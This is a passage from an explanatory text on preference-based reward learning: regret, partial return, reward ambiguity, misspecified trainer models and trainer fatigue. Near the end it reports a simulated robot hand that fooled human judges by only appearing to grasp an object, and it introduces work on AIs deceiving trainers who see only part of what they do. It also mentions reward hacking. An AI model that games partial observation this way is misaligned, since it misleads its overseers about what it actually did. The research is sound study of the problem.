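For the moves to the left, this is −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. Regret therefore depends on where a segment starts and ends as well as on the rewards along the way. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, while the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the second has lost any reward so far.

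When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures the quality of a decision regardless of how it turned out. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is still a bad decision if the ticket cost more than such tickets pay out on average.

### When partial return hides the best policy

Knox and colleagues next asked what could be learned under each preference model if people followed it exactly and compared every pair of segments infinitely often. They proved that choices based on regret always determine the set of optimal policies. Segments with zero regret rank highest and contain exactly the optimal actions, so the ranking identifies the best actions in every state. Choices based on partial return can fail to determine this set in three situations.

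The partial return model can fail if people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a prize or −10 with equal chance. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so it is the better choice only with the larger prize. But a person who always picks the higher partial return ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases. Random errors would help, because the rate at which the person picked the prize would show how much it was worth.

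The same failure can occur even when chance plays no part. Suppose an agent can leave a building immediately with a penalty of 10, or take two ordinary steps to another exit. The longer route is better if each step has a penalty of 4 and worse if each step has a penalty of 6. Someone who compares single steps without error would prefer an ordinary step to the immediate exit in both cases.

The model also fails when a task can end after different numbers of steps, even if people make random errors. In the corridor, adding a constant c = 2 to the true reward of −1 per step leaves the probability of every choice the same, but the reward becomes +1, so the best policy changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

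When each segment is a single step, the choices also carry no information about the discount factor γ. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, which is not discounted, but the best policy may depend heavily on γ.

### What people's choices look like

These proofs matter in practice only if people's choices resemble those a regret model predicts. Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step had a cost that depended on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. Participants learned these rules and drove the van before comparing segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

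The average loss was 0.62 under the partial return model and 0.57 under the regret model, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond roughly to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent. Neither model predicts individual choices well, but the regret model does better. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which the partial return model cannot explain.

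The regret model also led to better agents when there were few choices to learn from, though both models led to nearly optimal driving with larger sets. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the choices specifically to help the partial return model. Without those choices, agents trained with that model did worse than agents that moved at random.

The evidence comes from one small game whose rules the researchers taught to every participant. This let them calculate regret exactly, but it also gave participants an unusually good idea of which moves were best. However, the researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most positions. The regret model did better even though its assumption about people's knowledge was partly false.

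### Advantage mistaken for reward

Algorithms that assume partial return have nevertheless trained capable agents. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The partial-return and regret models both assign a number to each step, add up the numbers in each segment, and put the difference between the two sums into the same logistic formula. Fitting finds the numbers that best match people's choices. These approximate the reward if people judge by partial return, but if people judge by regret, they approximate the optimal advantage A\*, which the designer then unknowingly uses as a reward.

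In the corridor, a trainer who judges by regret would prefer right to left 73 per cent of the time in cell 1 and 88 per cent of the time in cells 2 and 3. With enough choices, the program could learn the exact advantages, which are 0 for moving right and −1 or −2 for moving left. Adding potential-based bonuses to the true reward gave the same advantages, and an agent that maximises them goes straight to the goal.

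The same is true in any task. The best action in each state has an optimal advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so maximising the sum gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Advantages are also easy to learn from, because each one immediately shows whether an action was a mistake. In simulations, Q-learning learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates. But a designer who knew the numbers were advantages could skip this stage and have the agent take the action with the highest advantage.

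When advantages are estimated, a constant error can again change what the planner does. If every estimate in the corridor is too high by e, a step left and back earns −2 + 2e, and bumping into the wall earns −1 + e. When e is above 1, both are positive, and a planner with γ = 1 never enters the goal. Estimates that are too low cause the opposite problem in a task that should continue, such as patrolling a building. If every loop has a negative total, the planner tries to end the task.

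Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 grid worlds of at most ten cells, using a program that chose between segments based on regret. They varied the number of choices, the length of the segments and the amount of noise, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent that took the action with the highest estimated advantage with one that used the estimates as rewards and planned ahead. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the highest total of the estimates around any loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. If any loop had a positive total, the planner did worse in tasks it should finish and better in tasks it should continue. If all loops had negative totals, the reverse was true. In the other two runs, both agents were close to optimal.

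The mistake is therefore often harmless, at least in very small worlds. But nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the best loop in a given set of estimates, so a designer cannot assume the mistake will be harmless.

Knox and colleagues partly remedy this by including segments that continue after the task has ended and fixing the reward for those extra steps at 0. In the corridor, one segment could start in cell 3, enter the goal and stay there for a step, for a total of c. Another could start in cell 1 and move right twice, for a total of 2c. A trainer who judges by regret finds no fault with either and picks each half the time. The totals must then be equal, so c must be 0, and the planner enters the goal. In the experiments, these segments moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away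 from ending the task often remains.

### Choosing a reply as TAMER chooses an action

Companies have used preferences to fine-tune language models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. People compare replies to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a model that gives each reply a score, called a reward. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores. A whole reply counts as one action, so each segment has only one step.

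In a conversation, a reply affects what the user says next, so a true reward would have to be added up over all the turns. But training makes the language model maximise the score of the current reply alone, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers do not justify this choice, and that single-step comparisons contain no information about γ, so they cannot justify it either.

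If people judge replies by regret, the gap disappears because the score then estimates the optimal advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Choosing the reply with the highest score is correct for any γ, and developers would not have to change any code.

On this reading, the method closely resembles TAMER. Both take a person's judgement of an action to cover its consequences, so neither adds up future approval. But TAMER's trainer rates one action at a time, so the ratings suggest a zero point between good and bad, whereas comparisons of replies to one prompt only show how the replies rank and by how much they differ. This is enough for choosing a reply, but it would be unsafe to add up the scores as rewards over a conversation, because the comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined. That constant could make long conversations look better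 or worse than short ones.

The regret reading is consistent with how developers train language models, but that does not establish that people compare replies by regret. To do so, they would have to anticipate where a conversation will go after each reply. The delivery van experiment cannot show that they do, because it tested a task with visible positions and a known goal.

### Changing how people choose

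Researchers can also try to make people's choices fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in the delivery game, without changing what counted as a good result, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). In one experiment, they displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. In others, they taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage choices by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

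They also tested a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In that version, regret differs from the *change in expected return*, which counts good luck in a segment's favour. To encourage choices based on that measure, they asked people which path they would prefer to start with.

| What the researchers changed | Intended basis for choices | Did choices fit it better? | Did agents learn better rewards? |
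|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the measure | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the measure | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people the measure | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Taught people the measure | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
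| Reworded the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded the question, with tunnels | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the measure had a clear effect, but it requires a program that already knows the true reward, which removes the need to learn it from preferences. Teaching is more practical. However, although people successfully learned to choose by partial return, the agents trained on their choices still performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's failure to identify the reward. Making people follow an assumption more closely does not help if their choices then lack the information the agent needs to learn the reward.

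Training people to choose by regret did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. These participants reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them. They also had less room to improve, since people's choices without training were already fairly close to regret. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to encourage people to choose by change in expected return significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead.

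Except in the experiment that displayed the measure, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation, although each person made dozens, so the results are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Who knows the best course of action?

To judge by regret, a person has to know, at least roughly, what the agent should have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when the person lacks expertise, and that regret is harder to compute than partial return. The program has to re-estimate the best possible behaviour each time it adjusts the reward function, and their method for doing so quickly was designed for small tasks.

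In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a less demanding assumption, that the person judges a segment by its reward plus the reward that the agent they are watching would probably collect afterwards. The person only needs to guess how that agent would carry on. In the corridor, an agent that chooses its moves by coin flip needs on average 6 more steps from cell 3 and 12 from cell 1. Moving right twice from cell 1 is worth −2 − 6 = −8, and moving left twice from cell 3 is worth −2 − 12 = −14. The person therefore prefers the moves to the right without needing to know the best policy.

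Unlike regret, this measure ignores where a segment starts. If the same agent steps left from cell 3 and then back, the segment is worth −8, as much as two good moves from cell 1. The algorithm, SP3O, relies on comparing many randomly chosen segments so that such differences even out. It uses the preferences to change the policy directly, without fitting a reward function.

Assmus and colleagues also show that segments can be too short or too long. Judgements of short segments depend heavily on the person's guess about the future, but a person can judge fewer long segments in the same time. In simulations, the best length increased with the amount of behaviour the judge could view.

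When simulated robots had to act for a long time, SP3O did better than three methods that compare whole runs, provided the segment length suited the task. But a program made the comparisons, using the reward that the agent actually went on to collect. The results show that the algorithm works if judges anticipate later reward in this way, but they don't show that people do so.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, keep the comparison with the best policy but also consider who produced the behaviour. Their version of regret is

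$$V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where μ is the policy that produced the behaviour. When the coin-flipping agent moves right from cell 2, the action value is −7 and the best value is −2, so the regret is 5. For an agent that always moves right, the same move has a regret of 0. Under the original definition, it is 0 for both, because the move itself is the best one.

Their algorithm, RePO, trains language models on this basis. They compared it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that also learns from preferences without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the replies, a small model had a win rate of 36.6 per cent when trained with RePO and 23.9 per cent with DPO. For a larger model, the rates were 55.1 and 32.9 per cent. RePO's lead over KTO, a method based on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses,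 was much smaller, and KTO did better with both models on another test, Arena-Hard.

Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions to maths problems and labelled the cut versions as worse than the complete ones. Adding these pairs to the training data improved DPO's accuracy on school-level problems by about 5 percentage points but made almost no difference to RePO. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO already favours reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The training preferences were all synthetic, with the maths preferences built from correct and incorrect answers, so RePO's results are evidence that regret is a useful training objective but cannot show whether people judge by it.

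## Different rewards that fit the same feedback

Comparisons of equally long segments leave an added constant in the reward undetermined. Praise for single moves leaves much more open. Suppose the corridor trainer has praised the agent for moving right from every cell, and the agent hasn't yet tried moving left. The learner takes praise to mean that no other move would have been better. At least three rewards then fit:

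- −1 for every move until the agent reaches the goal
- −1 for every move to the left
- −1 for every move that ends in cell 1

The trainer may care about reaching the goal, about moving right as such, or only about leaving cell 1 and staying out of it. (Penalties keep positive circuits out of the example.) Now move the goal to the left end and put a wall to the right of cell 3. The best moves from cells 1, 2 and 3 are:

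| Reward | Goal on the right | Goal on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Every move costs 1 | right, right, right | left, left, left |
| Moves to the left cost 1 | right, right, right | right, right, right |
| Moves that end in cell 1 cost 1 | right, right, either | either, right, either |

When the goal is on the left, an agent starting in cell 2 reaches it only under the first reward. Under the second, it pushes against the wall forever, and under the third, it stays in cells 2 and 3. In the original corridor, a single scolding for moving left from cell 3 would rule out the third reward, because that move carries no penalty under it, but no praise or scolding there would distinguish the first two. Knox and Stone's test with a blocked path showed a similar difference between agents that had learned a route and agents that had learned where the goal was.

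### When ambiguity does harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the problem exactly. Let f stand for a source of feedback, together with an assumption about how people produce it. For any reward R, f(R) is all the data that a trainer with that reward would give if they never stopped. If the true reward is R\*, the learner can narrow the candidates down only to the set

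$$\{R : f(R) = f(R^*)\}$$

The reward is ambiguous if this set has more than one member. More data of the same kind can't shrink the set, because the definition already allows for unlimited data. But a different assumption about the trainer can change it. If the learner took praise to mean that a move was better than every other move, the third corridor reward would no longer be in the set.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward. Let g(R) be the thing they need, such as the set of best policies in a particular environment. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two rewards,

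$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The first two rewards both make the agent walk right in the original corridor, so it doesn't matter which one the agent learns until the goal moves.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward from optimal behaviour and found that many rewards explain any one policy. A reward of 0 everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the most. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in most states. These rules produce a usable answer, but the behaviour gives no reason to think that it is the person's actual reward.

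Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what remains if the trainer marks every best action, so that unmarked actions must be worse. This excludes the all-zero reward unless every action really is equally good. To generate the rewards that still fit, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, with 0 for the goal. A reward fits if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the best actions and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the state value. In the corridor with γ = 1, setting Ψ to −3, −2 and −1 allows the true reward of −1 per move. Setting it to 0 everywhere means that moves to the right must earn 0 and moves to the left any negative amount, which gives the second reward in the list above.

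A person who sometimes errs reveals more, because the frequency of each error shows how bad it is. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. Leaving out its time subscripts, the rewards that fit such an expert's policy π are

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

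where ν(s) can again be any number for each state. Suppose a person moves right 73 per cent of the time in cell 1 and 88 per cent of the time in cells 2 and 3. With γ = 1, two choices of ν give these rewards:

| Move | ν = 0 everywhere | ν = −3, −2, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| Left from cell 1 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Right from cell 2 or 3 | −0.13 | −1.13 |
| Left from cell 2 or 3 | −2.13 | −1.13 |

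The first reward suggests that the person dislikes moving left. The second penalizes both directions equally, so the person seems only to want the task finished quickly. Both rewards predict the same behaviour.

The two rewards differ by a potential-based bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, behaviour identifies the reward only up to such a bonus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from small tables of states and actions to much more general ones, where the reward is also left undetermined in situations that never arise under the expert's policy. *Efficient Reward Identification* narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is zero in most places or has a simple repeating structure, which helps only if the person's real reward fits that assumption.

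Other types of feedback leave the reward ambiguous in other ways. For corrections, the table uses the simplest assumption in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), which is that one path is at least as good as another. A correction that gives the right action works like an action label.

| Feedback, and what the learner assumes about it | What it leaves undetermined | Does it fix the best policy in the same environment? |
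|---|---|---|
| Action labels that mark every best action | Every change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Exact advantages | Potential-based bonuses, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |
| Corrections that replace a path with one at least as good | Every reward that ranks those paths the same way, including 0 everywhere | Not necessarily |
| Noisy preferences by partial return, segments of equal length | An added constant | Only if the length of a run can't vary |
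| Noisy preferences by partial return, segments of any length | Only the reward for steps that can't happen | Yes |
| Error-free preferences by partial return | The scale, and in some tasks almost everything except order and sign | Not always |

The constant disappears in the fifth row because the trainer can compare one step with no step. If they prefer a corridor move to no step 27 per cent of the time, the logistic formula gives the move a reward of −1. This calculation relies heavily on people making errors at exactly the rate the formula assumes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that all their results also assume unlimited data and a correct model of the trainer.

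### When the environment changes

A reward that is good enough in one environment can fail in another that differs only slightly. The risky action, for example, yields +5 or, after a fall, −10, with equal chance, so it averages −2.5. A learner that knows only action values or advantages can't tell these rewards from +95 and −100, or from −105 and +100, which have the same average. If better shoes cut the chance of a fall to 10 per cent, the action's true value becomes 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, but under the two alternatives it would be 75.5 and −84.5.

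Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a change in the environment alters the likely outcomes of an action, then for any average reward, some reward function that fitted the earlier feedback perfectly will give the action that average. The result covers anything that can be computed from action values, including an expert's behaviour. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome, but potential-based bonuses can still mislead an agent when the environment changes.

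### Goals or errors

The results above take the link between a person's reward and their behaviour as known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the learner has to infer that link as well. They call it a *planner*: it takes a reward and produces a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A person's behaviour fits any pair of planner and reward that produces it. Someone who always walks right in the corridor might be any of these people:

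| What they want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal quickly | They plan well |
| Nothing in particular | They walk right whatever they want |
| To move right as such | They take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid moving right | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To stay away from the goal | They plan perfectly for the worst result |

The person in the third row chooses actions the way a TAMER agent does. This is a sound way to choose actions, but it doesn't accurately describe what most people want in a corridor.

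Moving the goal doesn't identify the reward, because if the person now walks left, the third explanation becomes a reward for whichever move they make in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any assumption about the planner, every reward fits the person's behaviour. An agent that maximises one of these rewards may do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity, even between a person who wants to reach the goal and one who wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running any fitting planner on its reward produces the person's policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The second, third and fourth rows require only the policy and a line or two of code, so they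 are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length.

A realistic account would also have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they would pay for wine or chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes the realistic account more complex than the absurd explanations. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, but they would have to know that account first.

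The theorem rules out learning a person's goals only when we assume nothing about that person. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance rules out the last two rows. Assuming that they look more than one step ahead rules out the third. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. They point out that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

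A button marked "good" also supplies an assumption about what the trainer's feedback means. Pressing the button is itself behaviour that the agent must interpret, so the label helps only if the trainer uses it as intended, but few trainers would deliberately reverse it. The agents in earlier studies learned games and robot tasks from assumptions as crude as "praise means right". This is decent evidence that modest assumptions are enough to teach a task. It is weaker evidence that the agents learned what their trainers wanted, because most of the tests took place in the training environment, where many wrong rewards lead to the right behaviour.

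### Keeping several rewards in play

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the feedback and then treat it as the true one. A learner can instead keep a probability for each candidate reward and update it with Bayes' rule. The more successful dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments did this with target policies.

Suppose the three corridor rewards are equally likely and the trainer names the best move correctly 90 per cent of the time. Asking which way to go from cell 1 in the original corridor does not help identify the reward, because the best move is the same under all three. Asking about cell 2 with the goal on the left is much more informative, because left is the best move only if every move has a reward of −1. If the trainer says "left", the probability of that reward rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 82 per cent. A second "left"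 raises it to 98 per cent.

An agent that works on many tasks can also use its mistakes to tell the possible rewards apart. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting badly, the person shows it what they would have done. The aim is to keep these surprises few. In the corridor, one walk into the wrong wall would prompt the demonstration that separates the first reward from the other two. Asking beforehand is clearly better where a wrong move could injure someone.

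When no more feedback is available, Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. With the goal on the left, γ = 0.9 and a start in cell 2, an agent could walk to the goal or keep right for ever:

| True reward | Loss from walking to the goal | Loss from keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| Every move costs 1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Moves to the left cost 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Moves that end in cell 1 cost 1 | 1 | 0 |

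Walking to the goal is the safer of the two plans, with a worst-case loss of 1.9 against 8.1 for keeping right. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest worst-case loss of any choice the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the designer knows the agent needs more feedback. But the calculation depends on the size of the rewards, which the designer can't learn from praise. If the penalty for each move to the left were 5 instead of 1, walking to the goal could lose 9.5, and keeping right would look safer. Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1, so their guarantee holds only if that range is right.

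### Combining signals, and doubting the written reward

Combining two kinds of feedback rules out any reward that doesn't fit both. For the risky action, the action value gives the average, −2.5, while scores for individual runs give the two outcomes, +5 and −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining sources always helps if each rules out rewards that the other can't. But they find that in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so the same kind of feedback from a second environment may help more than a second kind of feedback from the first.

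To combine signals, a program needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed one in 2020 under the name *reward-rational choice*. It treats every signal as a choice c from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour:

$$P(c \mid R) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\beta \times \text{expected return under } R \text{ of the behaviour } c \text{ stands for}\bigr)$$

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For a preference, the options are the two segments, and the formula becomes the usual logistic one. For a push on a robot arm, the options are the paths that different pushes would have produced. For a stop button, they are stopping and carrying on. The program can then combine all the signals by multiplying their probabilities.

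The list of options is an assumption about the trainer. If a program wrongly assumes that the trainer has a disapproval button, it will misinterpret their silence after a bad move, much as SABL did when it assumed the wrong kind of trainer.

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies similar reasoning to a reward that a programmer wrote by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the programmer wanted in the environments they had in mind. Suppose the programmer tested a penalty for moving left only in the original corridor, where it worked. A penalty for every move would have worked there too, so the agent considers both rewards possible. When the goal turns up on the left, it can ask for help or act cautiously instead of walking into the wall. The drawback is that the agent is just as uncertain about new things that are harmless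 as about new things that are dangerous, so it is cautious about both.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses preferences to repair a faulty written reward. Its simulated judges compare whole runs because of the evidence from Knox and colleagues against partial return. The tests therefore measure how well a method repairs the reward, not how well it copes with a wrong model of the judges.

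### Confident and mistaken

All these remedies fail if the learner gives the true reward little or no probability, which can happen when its model of the trainer is wrong. Suppose a learner assumes that each signal is correct 90 per cent of the time and is estimating whether right is the best move from cell 2. It doesn't allow for the trainer's reaction time, so it often attributes scoldings for other moves to this one. Of the first ten signals, six are scoldings and four are praise. Each surplus scolding multiplies the odds against moving right by nine, so the learner is 98.8 per cent sure that the move is wrong. After 50 signals in the same proportion, the odds against it are more than three billion to one.

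Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. A trainer who is right 90 per cent of the time should give about 5 wrong signals out of the 50. Here at least 20 are wrong whichever move is best, so neither candidate fits. A designer who checked for this would see that something was wrong with the model, but could not tell this from the learner's confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of a person's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

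*MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops, includes stress tests with the wrong β, the number that sets how reliably the judge is assumed to pick the better option. In one, the program sets β to 5 for preferences when the simulated judge's real value is 0.01. If two segments differ by 1 in return, the program's model puts the chance that the judge picks the better one at 99 per cent, but the real chance is about 50 per cent.

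People's departures from the model can also be systematic. Many would take 50 dollars today over 60 tomorrow, but would rather have 60 in 31 days than 50 in 30. No fixed discount factor produces both choices. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to find the best policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume that their behaviour doesn't change over time. If someone got lost in the corridor on Monday and walked straight through it on Tuesday, such a method would treat the change as inconsistency rather than learning.

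Optimisation makes these errors worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into true quality q and a spurious feature s that judges happened to reward:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose α is 0.6. A plain reply has quality q = 0.9 and s = 0, and a flashy one has q = 0.5 and s = 1. The learned reward r is 0.54 for the plain reply and 0.70 for the flashy one. If a language model starts out giving each reply half the time, the average quality of its replies is 0.70. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ lets the model move further from where it started. With λ = 0.1, the flashy reply's share rises to 83 per cent and the average quality falls to 0.57. With λ = 0.01, the model almost always gives the flashy reply.

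*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a working paper, considers a learner that can ask only a limited number of questions and gets wrong feedback only on certain inputs. It compares two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on those inputs. The learner can't tell which world it is in from good results on the other inputs.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore argues that a reward model must be reliable wherever optimisation will take the agent, as well as on the existing data. It describes methods that lower the estimated reward where the estimate is less trustworthy. These methods depend on a sound measure of trust, however, and the learner that was three billion to one sure about cell 2 would not lower its estimate there.

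## Errors that come from the trainer: fatigue, limited view and misplaced approval

An algorithm can interpret every signal as the trainer meant it and still learn the wrong behaviour. Trainers get tired, change their minds, disagree, judge things they can only partly see, and approve of what pleases them. More feedback reduces some of these errors but not others.

### Trainers who stop paying attention

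In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum spend up to 15 minutes training TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. In all four versions of the experiment, trainers gave more and more feedback at first, then much less.

The Mario agents stopped learning until the next key press, so they kept any mistakes they were still making. An algorithm that learns from silence can instead unlearn correct behaviour. Suppose SABL assigns a 99 per cent probability to moving right being correct in cell 2 of the corridor, and assumes a trainer who mostly rewards. With the silence rates used earlier (0.14 after a correct move and 0.86 after an incorrect one), each move right that gets no response divides the odds by about six. If the trainer looks away for three such moves, the probability falls to 30 per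 cent.

Knox and colleagues tried to regain trainers' attention by making a TAMER agent behave worse whenever the rate of feedback fell. According to Li and colleagues, trainers gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse. Some of the extra feedback presumably only corrected the mistakes introduced to attract it. The uncertainty chart in the Tetris experiment had also led to more feedback but worse performance.

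Competition worked better. Some museum visitors saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of family or friends training in the same room, and their agents did significantly better, especially among the best performers. These visitors didn't give significantly more feedback, so the leaderboard may have improved the quality of their feedback instead.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trainer's facial expressions could replace key presses. They trained a neural network to predict from two seconds of video whether a key press was positive or negative, with 66 to 78 per cent accuracy, depending on the group. They then replayed the recorded sessions using these predictions as feedback. In three of the four groups, the agents did little better than with random feedback. In the group whose faces were easiest to read, the agents scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when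 the signs were correct. The network made predictions only for moments when a trainer had pressed a key, so the experiment doesn't show that faces can supply feedback after the presses stop.

An agent can also save the trainer's attention for when the agent needs help. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) tested this in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube. Their method, SPARQ, asks a helper for the right action when progress worsens or stalls for a set number of steps. The arm must then wait before asking again, and it can ask only a limited number of questions.

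| When the arm asks | Success rate | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ needed half as many answers as constant asking, but asking at random times worked just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task. The result shows that the arm needed few answers, but not that asking during a stall is better than asking at other times. A program gave the answers, so the experiment also can't show whether people stay more attentive when an agent asks less often.

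### Trainers who disagree with each other or with themselves

The Mario agents improved quickly, then got worse partway through training. Li and colleagues attribute this to a change in what trainers wanted. At first, trainers taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Later they moved on to harder behaviour that required Mario to unlearn running to the right, such as picking up a mushroom, which earns no points.

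The agents recovered when they learned from the original feedback, which varied in strength, but not when Li and colleagues kept only whether it was positive or negative. Strong feedback may help an agent overturn an old habit. However, the game's score measures what the programmer wanted, and a trainer who now wanted mushrooms might have been happy with a lower score. Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings given close together in time, which helps when a trainer's standards drift but does not show which of two successive goals the trainer would finally choose.

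An agent's trainers can also want different things. Suppose two people train the corridor agent. One wants it to go straight to the goal, and the other wants it to fetch a parcel from cell 1 first. In cell 2, the first trainer gives +1 for right and −0.5 for left, and the second gives −0.5 for right and +1 for left. If they give equal amounts of feedback, TAMER's prediction averages 0.25 for both moves and favors neither. If the first trainer gives two thirds of the feedback, the averages are 0.5 for right and 0 for left, so the agent heads for the goal. It follows the more active trainer even if that trainer is wrong.

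Preferences can hide disagreement between people. If 60 per cent of people always choose to move right and 40 per cent always choose to move left, the logistic formula gives moving right a reward only 0.41 higher. One person with a slight preference for moving right would produce the same result. More comparisons make this estimate more precise, but they don't reveal the two groups unless the program records who made each choice. Cobot avoided this problem by learning separately for each user.

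### Judging what the trainer can see

In 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human preferences learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The people who judged it may have been attentive and entirely consistent, but their approval reinforced this positioning rather than actual grasping.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when the trainer sees only part of what the agent does. After seeing an observation o, the trainer gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o), and judges the agent by the average return:

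$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true return. An algorithm that assumes the trainer saw everything learns G_obs and treats it as G.

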